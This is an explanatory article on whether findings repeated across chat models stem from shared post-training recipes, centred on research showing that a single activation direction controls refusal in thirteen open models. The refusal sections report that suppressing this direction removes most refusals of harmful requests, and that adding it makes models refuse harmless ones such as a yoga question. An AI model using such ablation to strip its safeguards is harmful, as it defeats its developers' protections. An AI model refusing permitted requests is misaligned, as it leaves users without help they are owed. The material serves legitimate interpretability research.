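# Do findings replicated across chat models reflect shared post-training recipes?

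## What could make the same finding appear in many language models?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The ones most people use, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are chat models, which developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Researchers who study the inside of these models usually work with a few at a time. When a result holds in models from several developers, researchers tend to describe it as a result about language models in general. In a well-known example, researchers traced the refusal of harmful requests in thirteen chat models to a single direction in each model's internal activations (explained below).

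A result found in many language models may not hold for language models in general. Developers build their models from similar parts, train them on overlapping text and turn them into assistants by similar methods. Any of these similarities could explain why a result recurs, and a model built differently might not show it. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that nobody has defined the population of language models that the studied ones are meant to represent. Without that definition, it is unclear what we can infer about other models from a mechanism found in one.

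### How a chat model is made

The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) divides training into four stages. The first, pretraining, uses the most text and produces a base model. The model predicts the next token throughout billions of tokens of running text. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Open models get most of this text from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's series of web snapshots.

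A base model continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, some dated news items and a remark about the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on Llama 3.1, names Bush, gives the dates of his presidency and stops.

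Post-training is all the training after pretraining that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers token by token. Some of these answers are refusals. Jurafsky and Martin, for example, reprint a refusal to explain how to get someone's social security number. The next stage is preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. A person or another model judges which answer is better, and training makes that answer more probable and the other less so. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this using a reward model, a second network that scores answers, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs directly. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics.

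Developers fill in this outline differently, and a developer's recipe is its choice of methods, data, prompt format and order of steps. By Lambert's account, the recipe for OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 used about 10,000 SFT examples, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, in 2024, used about a million SFT examples, a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. In 2026 several developers train specialist models for separate skills and then merge them by distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of others. Lambert thinks recipes have grown more varied. Some leave out the usual steps. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family, includes a version that applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

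Nearly all of these recipes use a chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's message from the assistant's reply. When a user types "Who wrote The Origin of Species?", the software around the model first writes a marker for the system message and a standing instruction, such as to answer concisely. It then adds a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues with "Charles Darwin" and a stop marker. The network processes all of this as one string of tokens and is still only predicting the next one. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 2* notes that model families use different markers but the same structure.

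### Activations and directions

As a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations. Activations change with every prompt, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training. You can picture each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number.

A direction in that space can stand for a concept. A common way to look for one is to collect activations $h$ on texts that have the concept and on texts that lack it, and to subtract the averages:

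$$v = \text{mean}(h \text{ with the concept}) - \text{mean}(h \text{ without it})$$

The projection $h \cdot v / \lVert v \rVert$ measures how far a new activation $h$ lies along $v$. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) repeats the classic example from word vectors, in which "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so adding one fixed vector to "king" gives a vector near "queen".

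Lee and colleagues stress that a concept can be readable from a direction in a model's activations without the model using that direction to produce its output. To show that the model does use it, a researcher has to change the activation along the direction and check that the output changes to match.

Directions also do not capture everything, since some models represent the days of the week in a circle. Results also depend heavily on how the researcher defines the concept. In a small network trained on the board game Othello, a linear readout distinguished black stones from white with 62–75% accuracy, but "mine" from "yours" with 99%. Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim tied to a particular model, layer, concept and dataset. They add that a result in one model may not hold in another with different data or architecture.

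### Ten models, one phrase

Suppose a researcher tests ten chat models from ten developers, and all ten open their replies with "Great question!" Five explanations are possible.

1. **The pretraining objective.** Any network that learns to predict text might fall back on stock phrases, since common strings are safe predictions.
2. **Similar pretraining text.** All ten models read the same web forums, where people reply to each other in this way.
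3. **Similar architecture.** All ten are transformers, the standard network design, and something in the design might favor short, familiar openings.
4. **A shared post-training recipe.** The people who rated answers for all ten developers liked compliments, or nine developers trained on the tenth one's outputs.
5. **A shared measuring method.** The researcher put the same fifty flattering prompts to every model, and other prompts would have drawn no compliment.

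If any one of these five explanations is true, we should expect to see the finding in all ten models. That result therefore gives no reason to prefer one explanation over another, and an eleventh model with the same background wouldn't give one either. A model that lacks one of the five proposed causes would help distinguish between them.

ChatGPT overuses "delve", "intricate" and similar words in scientific prose. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) considers seven possible causes, including pretraining data, architecture and human feedback. The words are much rarer in scientific abstracts, news and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's writing, which is evidence against pretraining data as the cause. The paper also compares the base and chat versions of Llama 2, which have the same architecture. Only the chat version predicted ChatGPT's rewrites of scientific abstracts better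 than the human originals. Its per-word entropy, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 0.886 on the rewrites and 1.051 on the originals, compared with 1.633 and 1.616 for the base version.

In a follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base and chat versions of a Llama 3.2 model continue nearly 10,000 half-finished abstracts. The base version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the chat version used it 51.4 times. They also asked people to choose between pairs of abstracts, and people chose the one with more such words in 52.4% of 4,039 judgments. Preference training could plausibly amplify this slight preference. Comparing the base and chat versions places the cause somewhere in post-training, but it can't identify the step because the chat version went through both SFT and preference optimization.

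### Cases where each explanation holds

All five causes are plausible. Each seems to explain at least one finding, although the evidence isolates some causes much better than others.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), the best-known attempt to derive models' behavior from their training objective, starts from the task of predicting the next word of Internet text. It concludes that models should do better when the right answer is a probable string, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant, such as forming an acronym. Experiments on a range of models supported this prediction. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test on OpenAI's o1, whose training recipe put much more weight on reasoning, and found the same trend in weaker form. The effect therefore persisted under a different recipe, but the prediction depends on both the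 objective and the text, and this test does not separate their effects.

Trott's own experiment has a similar limit. He tracked attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that attend to the preceding token, in nine training runs at each of four Pythia model sizes. The heads appeared very consistently at around 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. This may be because such heads are useful for predicting text, but all the runs also had the same training data and nearly the same architecture, either of which could have contributed.

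The evidence for training text as a cause is cleaner. Lee and colleagues describe work on GPT-J and OLMo 7B in which a simple linear map led from a country to its capital, but none led from a company to its chief executive. The training data often mentions countries together with their capitals but rarely mentions companies together with their chief executives. The training objective and architecture were the same for both relations. It remains unclear whether frequency is the cause of the difference, or the only cause.

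A shared architecture can produce the same finding in many models, and the clearest example is the attention sink. In many transformers, a large share of attention goes to the first token even when that token carries no useful information. The usual formula for attention, softmax, forces the weights to add up to one, so the model must assign all of its attention even when no token is useful. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that models of up to a billion parameters, trained without this normalization, predicted text about as well and had no sinks. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax attention must form sinks on a certain class of tasks, and shows that another formula solves the same task without them. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), an added gate removed the sinks from models with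 1 billion and 15 billion parameters. A researcher who studied only softmax models, however many, could easily have mistaken sinks for a consequence of predicting text.

The closest controlled analogy to a shared post-training recipe comes from text encoders, which turn a sentence into a single vector. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) compares how the outputs of eight encoders with different pretraining degrade as noise corrupts the input. The off-the-shelf encoders differed widely, but after all eight were trained further with the same recipe, their responses to word-level noise were nearly identical, with a spread between models of about 2%. Encoders are not chat models, but the experiment shows that a shared training step late in the process can make different models behave alike.

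The measuring method can itself produce agreement between models. Many studies score how similarly two models represent the same inputs. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that common scores stay above zero even for unrelated representations, by an amount that grows roughly as $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ the number of inputs. Reporting the best match over all pairs of layers inflates the score further, because two 32-layer models offer 1,024 pairs to pick from. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling how inputs were paired between models to measure the score produced by chance. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbors remained.

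Causes can also overlap. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones, and attributes much of the similarity to architecture. But it uses one of the similarity scores that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated, so some of that 0.864 may come from how similarity was measured.

### What each explanation predicts

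| Explanation | Base models | Models with a different recipe | Future models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining objective | Finding present | Present, perhaps weaker | Present while developers pretrain on next-token prediction |
| Similar pretraining text | Present if the text contains the pattern | Present, perhaps weaker | Changes when the text changes |
| Similar architecture | Present, sometimes even before training | Present | Gone once developers replace the component responsible |
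| Shared recipe | Absent or much weaker | Absent, or different in form | Lasts as long as the recipe |
| Shared measuring method | Present under the same method | Present under the same method | Gone under a better method or a proper control |

Base models are the most useful test of the recipe explanation because they have been pretrained but not post-trained. They cannot separate the effects of objective, text and architecture, because a base model has all three. A base model may also follow a question with more questions, leaving no reply whose opening words researchers can inspect. Researchers therefore have to write the prompt so that an answer is the natural continuation.

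It is also quite likely that pretraining and the post-training recipe both contribute to a finding. Lambert describes a view of post-training as elicitation, meaning that it mostly draws out what the base model already contains, though he thinks this fits light recipes better than the compute-heavy ones now used at the frontier. On this view, post-training could strengthen a finding that is faint in the base model.

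### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Anyone with access to all current chat models could check whether a finding holds in each of them. However many models there were, this would not show that the finding follows from training on next-token prediction, because that claim covers every model trained that way, including models that nobody has built yet.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) offers a principle that seems to bridge the two: behavior shared across many systems should depend mainly on the features they share. That is reasonable, but today's chat models share much besides the objective, and the principle gives no way to tell which shared feature is responsible for a given behavior.

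SFT can also cause confusion because it uses the same next-token loss as pretraining. A habit that a model picks up from ten thousand polite example answers literally comes from next-token prediction, but it depends on those particular answers, and a developer who wrote different ones would get a different habit. The claim worth testing is that the pretraining objective produces the property. One base model that clearly lacks the property under a fair test is enough to refute that claim, though not the claim that current chat models have the property.

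## What was found about refusal in thirteen chat models?

Chat models refuse some requests, such as one to write a blackmail message. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported that one direction in a model's activations largely controls whether the model refuses. They found such a direction in each of thirteen open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Their claims are narrower than the title suggests. They wrote about open-source chat models, called their result closer to an "existence proof" than a careful study of the best method, and warned that it might not hold for larger, proprietary or future models.

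### Measuring the direction

Arditi and colleagues first gave every model 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones and recorded its activations. The harmful requests, such as one for phishing scam ideas, came from public safety benchmarks. The harmless ones, such as "Put together a memorial day speech", came from Alpaca, a public dataset of everyday instructions.

Write $x_i^{(l)}(t)$ for the activation at layer $l$ and token position $i$ when the model reads request $t$. The difference in means from the previous section then becomes

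$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{harmful}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{harmless}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

The length of this vector is the distance between the two averages. Arditi and colleagues computed a separate vector at every layer for each chat-template token after the request (the markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's). They then used a validation set of another 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests to pick the vector that most influenced refusal in each model. The final test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, which covers ten kinds of harm, and another 100 harmless requests from Alpaca.

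To check that the models use this direction, the researchers also changed the activations. When they suppressed the direction, the models refused fewer harmful requests and otherwise behaved much as before. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests too. Gemma 7B normally answers a question about the health benefits of yoga with a list, but with the direction added it declined, saying yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal in these models.

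### Thirteen models from four developers

The thirteen models belong to five families, and Alibaba and Meta made nine of them.

| Family | Developer | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Alignment training | Usual opening of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Chat | Alibaba | 1.8, 7, 14, 72 | Fine-tuning | "I'm sorry", "As an AI" |
| Yi Chat | 01.AI | 6, 34 | Fine-tuning | "I'm sorry" |
| Gemma IT | Google | 2, 7 | Preference optimization | "I cannot" |
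| Llama 2 Chat | Meta | 7, 13, 70 | Preference optimization | "I cannot" |
| Llama 3 Instruct | Meta | 8, 70 | Preference optimization | "I cannot" |

Testing another size from the same family probably adds less evidence than testing a model from a new developer, so thirteen models from five families provide less evidence than thirteen unrelated models would. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of safety behavior in many models, found that refusal varies less within families than between them, even across generations and sizes. Llama models refused acceptable requests at similar rates from Llama 2 7B (6.6%) to Llama 3.1 8B (8.6%), while the rate stayed low across Qwen models. The audit attributes this pattern to each developer's safety training, which seemed to matter more than size.

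The developers' choices also tend to occur together. Qwen and Yi both learned to refuse through fine-tuning, tend to open refusals with "I'm sorry", and use the same chat template. The Google and Meta models all went through preference optimization and tend to open refusals with "I cannot", although their templates differ.

The refusal direction appeared after both types of alignment training, so it can't depend on preference optimization alone. But the comparison is limited, because every fine-tuned model came from Alibaba or 01.AI and every preference-optimized one came from Google or Meta. If the two groups had differed, the cause could have been the training method or something else about the developers. All thirteen models had also gone through some kind of safety training, so the main experiments included no model that lacked the suspected cause, although an appendix briefly examines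 base models.

### How the method could add to the agreement

Arditi and colleagues measured all thirteen models in the same way. This makes the results comparable, but any quirk of the method would affect all of them.

A request for a phishing scam differs from a request for a Memorial Day speech in topic and tone as well as in harmfulness. Any model that represents text reasonably well will have different average activations on the harmful and harmless sets, so researchers are almost certain to find some direction that separates them. The researchers also dropped harmful requests that a model would probably answer and harmless ones that it would probably refuse. This makes sense for studying refusal, but it removes the borderline requests on which models from different developers would be most likely to disagree.

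Many later studies drew their requests from the same sources. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, takes its 450 harmful requests from AdvBench, one of the 2024 sources, and its 450 harmless ones from Alpaca. If the choice of requests distorted the 2024 result, a study like this would repeat the distortion.

Results from better-matched requests give some reassurance. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals for safety reasons with refusals for lack of knowledge, such as when a user asks about something fictional. Son and colleagues wrote 213 sets of four requests on the same topic and in the same format. In one template, the user asks for someone's phone number. One version names a person who doesn't exist, another names a real and sensitive target, and each has a near-identical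 partner that the model can properly answer. Subtracting the activations on each partner removes most of the difference in topic. Both kinds of refusal still had a clear direction, and the two directions were similar. However, the researchers kept only sets on which all their models refused and answered as intended, so their data also excludes requests on which the models disagreed.

The researchers read activations only at the template tokens after the request, a natural place to look because the model has by then read the whole request and is about to reply. But developers introduce these tokens in post-training, and the tokens always precede an assistant's answer, so a direction measured there could easily reflect what post-training taught the model to do at that point. The 2024 study doesn't show whether the same direction would have emerged at the last word of the request.

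For an 80-layer Llama 3 model with five template tokens after the request, the researchers chose the best of 400 candidate directions, one for each layer and token. They tested it on fresh requests, so luck in the selection can't explain its effect. But the procedure returns exactly one direction for every model, so it can show that one direction is enough to change refusal, but not whether other directions would do the same.

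To count refusals, Arditi and colleagues searched each reply for twelve phrases, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot". They had also selected the refusal direction partly by wording, scoring candidate directions by the probability that the reply would begin with one of the model's usual refusal openings. The method therefore favors directions that control these openings. It would detect few refusals in a model whose developer had trained it to change the subject politely.

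Because phrase matching has limits, the researchers added a second score from Llama Guard 2, a Meta model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe. The two scores can disagree. When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, one altered model said it was happy to help and then explained that the Earth is round, which is a safe reply that contains no refusal phrase. The second score can't distinguish answers from refusals on harmless requests, because both are safe, so the evidence that adding the direction causes refusals depends on the phrase list.

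How much this matters depends on how models refuse. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 90% of refusals were explicit and that none of the models it tested hedged, although about half apologized little or not at all. A list of phrases that includes "I cannot" as well as "I'm sorry" should catch most refusals of this kind. Arditi and colleagues also checked whether suppressing the direction had merely made it harder for Llama 3 8B to produce the stock phrases. The model could still repeat a refusal sentence when asked.

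None of these choices could have created the whole effect. An arbitrary vector would not make Gemma refuse to talk about yoga, whichever phrases the researchers counted as refusals. But the choices could have made the models look more alike than they are, and the selection step is much of the reason the direction is described as "single".

### Differences between the models

A direction controlled refusal in all thirteen models, but its location varied. The best candidate direction came from the last template token in nine models, the fifth-last in three and the second-last in Gemma 2B. The chosen layer ranged from about a quarter to over three quarters of the way through the network.

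The strength of the effect also varied, even within a model family. Arditi and colleagues added the direction while models processed harmless validation requests, and reported the average log-odds that a model would open with a refusal. The figure was 7.7 for Llama 3 8B, or odds of about 2,000 to one in favor of refusing, and 0.13 for Llama 3 70B, or roughly even odds. This may overstate the real gap, because they ranked candidate directions by the effect of suppressing them and required only that adding them push the odds of refusal past even. Another candidate might have induced refusal more strongly in the larger model.

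The families also responded differently to system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Llama 2's default prompt tells the model at length to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's just says that it is a helpful assistant. Suppressing the direction removed most refusals in Qwen models with or without the system prompt, but Llama 2 models still refused much more often with theirs than without it. The prompts' wording does not seem to explain this, since giving Qwen models the Llama 2 prompt made little difference. When the researchers tried twelve different system prompts on one model from each family, Llama 2 7B again varied far more than Qwen 7B. They suspect that Llama 2 models are simply more responsive to system-level instructions.

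### One direction or several

Later studies found more than one direction that controls refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimization instead of subtracting averages. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found whole cones of directions that influence refusal. A cone here is the set of all vectors

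$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

where the $b_i$ are perpendicular to each other and at least one $\lambda_i$ is above zero. Perpendicular directions can still affect one another as activations pass through later layers, so Wollschläger and colleagues also looked for directions that remain unaffected when a researcher intervenes on the others. They found several of these as well, and concluded that more than one mechanism drives refusal.

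Models also refuse for different reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven categories of refusal. Some concern safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others cover requests that are too vague to answer, that need abilities the model lacks, or that treat the model as a person. The last category covers harmless requests that models refuse by mistake.

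Researchers compare directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for most pairs of categories had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular. The directions for the safety categories were more similar to each other than to the rest.

Despite these differences, adding almost any of the eleven directions made Gemma refuse nearly all prompts. Joad and colleagues tested each direction on 100 prompts that the model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unaltered model refused half of each set. With a direction added, Gemma refused 92–100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93–100% of those it should answer. The style of the refusals differed between directions. For example, a direction from requests that treat the model as a person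 made it stress that it isn't human, while one from vague requests made it say that it was confused.

The direction from incomplete requests was a clear exception in at least one model, Qwen 7B, where it had essentially no effect and left refusal rates at 50% and 47%. It was also the weakest of the eleven directions in Llama 3 8B. Suppressing a direction also produced less uniform results than adding one. When Joad and colleagues suppressed the safety direction, refusals for safety reasons largely disappeared, but many other refusals remained.

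To explain this pattern, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A small core of features was active across the refusal categories, while many others were specific to one or a few categories. The eleven directions could be different mixtures of features that all include this core. When they added random sets of features instead, the effect was much weaker.

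Son and colleagues reached a similar view with their matched requests. The directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals had cosines of 0.70–0.79, higher than most pairs in Joad and colleagues' study. Matching the requests may account for part of this gap, since differences in topic make directions less similar. But Son and colleagues also report cosines from the layer where the two directions agree most, which raises the figures. The overlap was also asymmetric. A classifier trained on safety refusals was 80–86% accurate on knowledge refusals, while one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals, where chance is 50%.

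How well a single direction describes refusal also depends on the model. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) measured how much of a set of refusal directions the best single direction captures. For refusals of harmful requests, the share was 74–80% in all three models tested. For mistaken refusals of harmless requests, it was 33 percentage points lower in a Llama model but only 4 and 6 points lower in the other two. Studying only the Llama model would have led to too strong a conclusion about this difference.

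The 2024 result therefore holds up well in that one direction is usually enough to control whether a chat model refuses, but it is wrong about how many such directions a model has.

### Harmfulness or refusal

Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction for its effect, but noted that it might represent something like "harm" or "danger". This matters for the recipe explanation because a model could plausibly learn what is harmful from pretraining text, whereas the habit of answering "I cannot" looks more like something that post-training adds.

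Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. At the last token of the user's request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, while at the last template token they grouped by whether the model was going to refuse. The researchers computed one direction at each position. Adding either direction made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 models refuse harmless requests, but the two directions were nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine of about 0.1.

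A further test separated the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions. The researchers described a harmless request, such as one about making a cake, and asked the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. The model normally answered "No". It switched to "Certainly" when they added the harmfulness direction, but generally still answered "No" when they added the refusal direction.

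One reader objected that "No" is a valid answer to this question rather than a refusal, so the test might show that the refusal direction fails to produce real refusals. In their reply on the forum LessWrong, the researchers largely accepted the point. They wrote that the direction may work only shallowly, by making the model produce words it has learned to use for refusing, and that it is still an open question whether models have any deeper concept of declining to answer.

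This fits uncomfortably well with the 2024 method, which read activations at template tokens and picked the direction that most influenced the opening words of a reply. Measurements there probably capture something close to the decision to refuse, or even the habit of phrasing refusals in a certain way. If the sampled developers all train their models to decline in a few stock phrases, we could find such a direction repeatedly without learning much about how language models represent harm.

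### Other languages and newer models

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated the 2024 requests from English into thirteen languages, from German to Yoruba. A direction computed from English requests influenced refusal in all of them. Directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai requests also influenced refusal in other languages, and the vectors for different languages were roughly parallel. Refusals in Thai don't begin with "I cannot", so the direction can't simply represent a few English words. It may still represent a general tendency to produce refusal wording in the language of the conversation.

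"Universal" in the title refers to languages within a model. The study tested several models, but they came from the Yi, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, made by the same four developers as in 2024. Wollschläger, Son, Joad and their colleagues all worked with Gemma, Llama and Qwen models too. We have learned a lot about refusal in those families from these studies, but they have added very little variety in developers. Cristofano (2026), in *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs*, hypothesizes more broadly that models with different architectures and training share a single refusal circuit.

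The 2024 sample also predates reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four such models and found directions that influence refusal in each. The effect was less reliable than in the earlier chat models, and intervening on these directions did more damage to the models' other abilities.

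A single direction may fit these models less well because their training was different. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, had specifically learned to reason about safety policies. Alternatively, the decision to refuse may no longer happen in one place. Yamaguchi and colleagues had each model write several chains of thought for the same request and several answers for each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed with each other much more than answers from different chains did, so at least part of the decision happens during reasoning.

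Two of the four models were trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, although one started from a Llama model and the other from a Qwen model. When Yamaguchi and colleagues began both models' chains of thought with the same sentence, their refusal behavior tended to be similar. The researchers suggest that both models may have picked up this pattern from DeepSeek-R1.

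## How much do AI developers share training methods and data?

The thirteen chat models with a refusal direction came from four developers. Developers read each other's papers, download the same public datasets and train on each other's outputs. Agreement between the models is therefore weaker evidence that the finding doesn't depend on any one developer's choices than it would be if the developers had trained them independently. How much this matters for refusal depends on what the developers share. Those who use the same safety dataset train their models on identical refusals, while those who share only a method, such as supervised fine-tuning, may train on entirely different ones.

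### Post-training methods

Most current recipes descend from the one that OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022, though researchers have since replaced parts of it. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for testing whether a text was in a model's training data, describes two of the replacements, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. The nonprofit Ai2 used SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order, for both Tülu 3 and *Olmo 3*.

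Google writes in its *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) that it mostly followed the approach it had used for Gemma 3. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) summarizes that approach as distillation combined with several variants of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describe the newer step of merging specialist models by distillation. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes models internally, lists the stages used for the Swiss model Apertus.

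| Model | Developer | Post-training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Ai2 | SFT, DPO, then RLVR |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Project Apertus | SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO, then a final alignment stage |
| Gemma 4 | Google | Distillation and reinforcement learning, with an added thinking mode |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | SFT and reinforcement learning for each specialist, then distillation from more than ten of them |
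| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | SFT, RLVR, then two rounds of distillation from more than ten specialists |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | Distillation from twelve specialists into one model |

Anyone can download these models. Developers of closed models such as Claude disclose much less about their recipes, so the comparison may not hold for those models.

Some of the similarities go down to the formula. To merge its specialists, DeepSeek minimizes

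$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the final model's probabilities for the next token, $\pi_{E_i}$ is those of specialist $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight that DeepSeek gives to that specialist. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when both models assign the same probabilities and grows as they differ. If the final model splits its probability 50–50 between two tokens and the specialist splits it 90–10, the divergence is about 0.51. The final model writes an answer, the specialist in that subject assigns its own probabilities to each token, and training moves the final model towards the specialist.

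NVIDIA's objective is the same weighted divergence in different notation. DeepSeek computes it over the whole vocabulary, while NVIDIA estimates it from the tokens that the model wrote. Both companies cite the same 2025 work from Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, among their sources for the method. They also both use GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and favors those that score above the group's average. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) credits GRPO to a 2024 DeepSeek paper.

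The recipes still differ in ways that could matter. Ai2 runs DPO before reinforcement learning, and the Apertus developers run it afterwards. DeepSeek no longer trains a separate reward model on large numbers of human judgments. For tasks that a program can't check, the model that writes the answers also grades them against written criteria, and DeepSeek needs only a small set of human annotations.

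For refusal, the content of the training data may matter more than the sequence of methods. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tracked Olmo 3 7B through its training stages on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that models should generally refuse. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them, and the Instruct version to only 3.0% after SFT. DPO then raised the rate, and the final model ended at 3.9%. Almost all of the improvement came with SFT, and so from the particular example answers used in it, although a fall in unsafe answers isn't quite the same as a rise in refusals.

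NVIDIA used distillation to merge its specialist models. All came from the same base model, but several had gone through SFT on different data, and distillation from these worked poorly. A short round of SFT on a specialist's own kind of data before distillation raised the final model's score on BrowseComp, a web-search test, from 33.0 to 44.4, but made almost no difference on a test of difficult academic questions. NVIDIA suspects that the different SFT data had given the models different ways of reasoning. If so, models with the same base and training methods can still behave quite differently when their data differs.

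### What developers disclose about safety data

NVIDIA gives the most complete account. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a smaller model in the same family as Ultra, NVIDIA took harmful requests from four existing datasets: Nemotron Content Safety v2, Gretel Safety Alignment v1, Harmful Tasks and Red-Team-2K. It added synthetic requests, including some meant to provoke unnecessary refusals. For each request, it used classifiers and other information to choose a type of response, such as giving helpline details, refusing with a brief explanation, or answering only the harmless part. Each training example is a short chain of thought about why the request might be unsafe, followed by an answer of the chosen type. NVIDIA adapted this procedure from OpenAI's deliberative alignment method.

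NVIDIA reused the resulting 45,000 examples for Nemotron 3 Ultra and translated them into six languages, bringing the total to about 135,000. It used automatic back-translation to remove poor translations. This model's refusals in German and Japanese therefore partly derive from the same English examples, so agreement between those languages is weak evidence of whether refusal would arise separately in each.

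Ai2 publishes its data, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused the Olmo 3 recipe, reproduces Ai2's list of datasets. CoCoNot, a public collection of requests that a model shouldn't simply comply with, supplies 10,957 of the about 2.1 million SFT examples and 2,203 of the 150,000 preference pairs. Other safety examples in Ai2's data derive from WildGuardMix, another public dataset.

Google describes its goals and filters but names no safety dataset. Its policies for Gemma 4 cover child sexual abuse, dangerous content, sexually explicit material, hate speech and harassment. It removes unsafe outputs from the training examples and, to reduce made-up answers, includes examples of hedging and refusing. DeepSeek's account of post-training describes no safety data.

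The reports disclose too little to tell how many refusal examples the developers have in common. NVIDIA names four datasets, and they don't include CoCoNot or WildGuardMix, which Ai2 used. This is some evidence that the two developers used different examples. The reports don't give outsiders enough information to make the same comparison for Google's or DeepSeek's models.

### Public datasets

Datasets with different names can have a common origin. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, both used in safety research, draw on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) trained a detector of harmful requests on one of these datasets and tested it on the other. After a reviewer raised the overlap, the researchers repeated the test on 412 requests that shared little wording with the training data and used attack strategies absent from it.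 Performance fell modestly, so the common source had helped the detector but wasn't the main reason for the result.

NVIDIA also uses WildChat, taking prompts for its chat data from there and from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. It had another model write new replies. The safety data for Olmo 3 and the chat data for Nemotron 3 Ultra may therefore both come partly from what people typed into ChatGPT, although NVIDIA didn't keep ChatGPT's replies.

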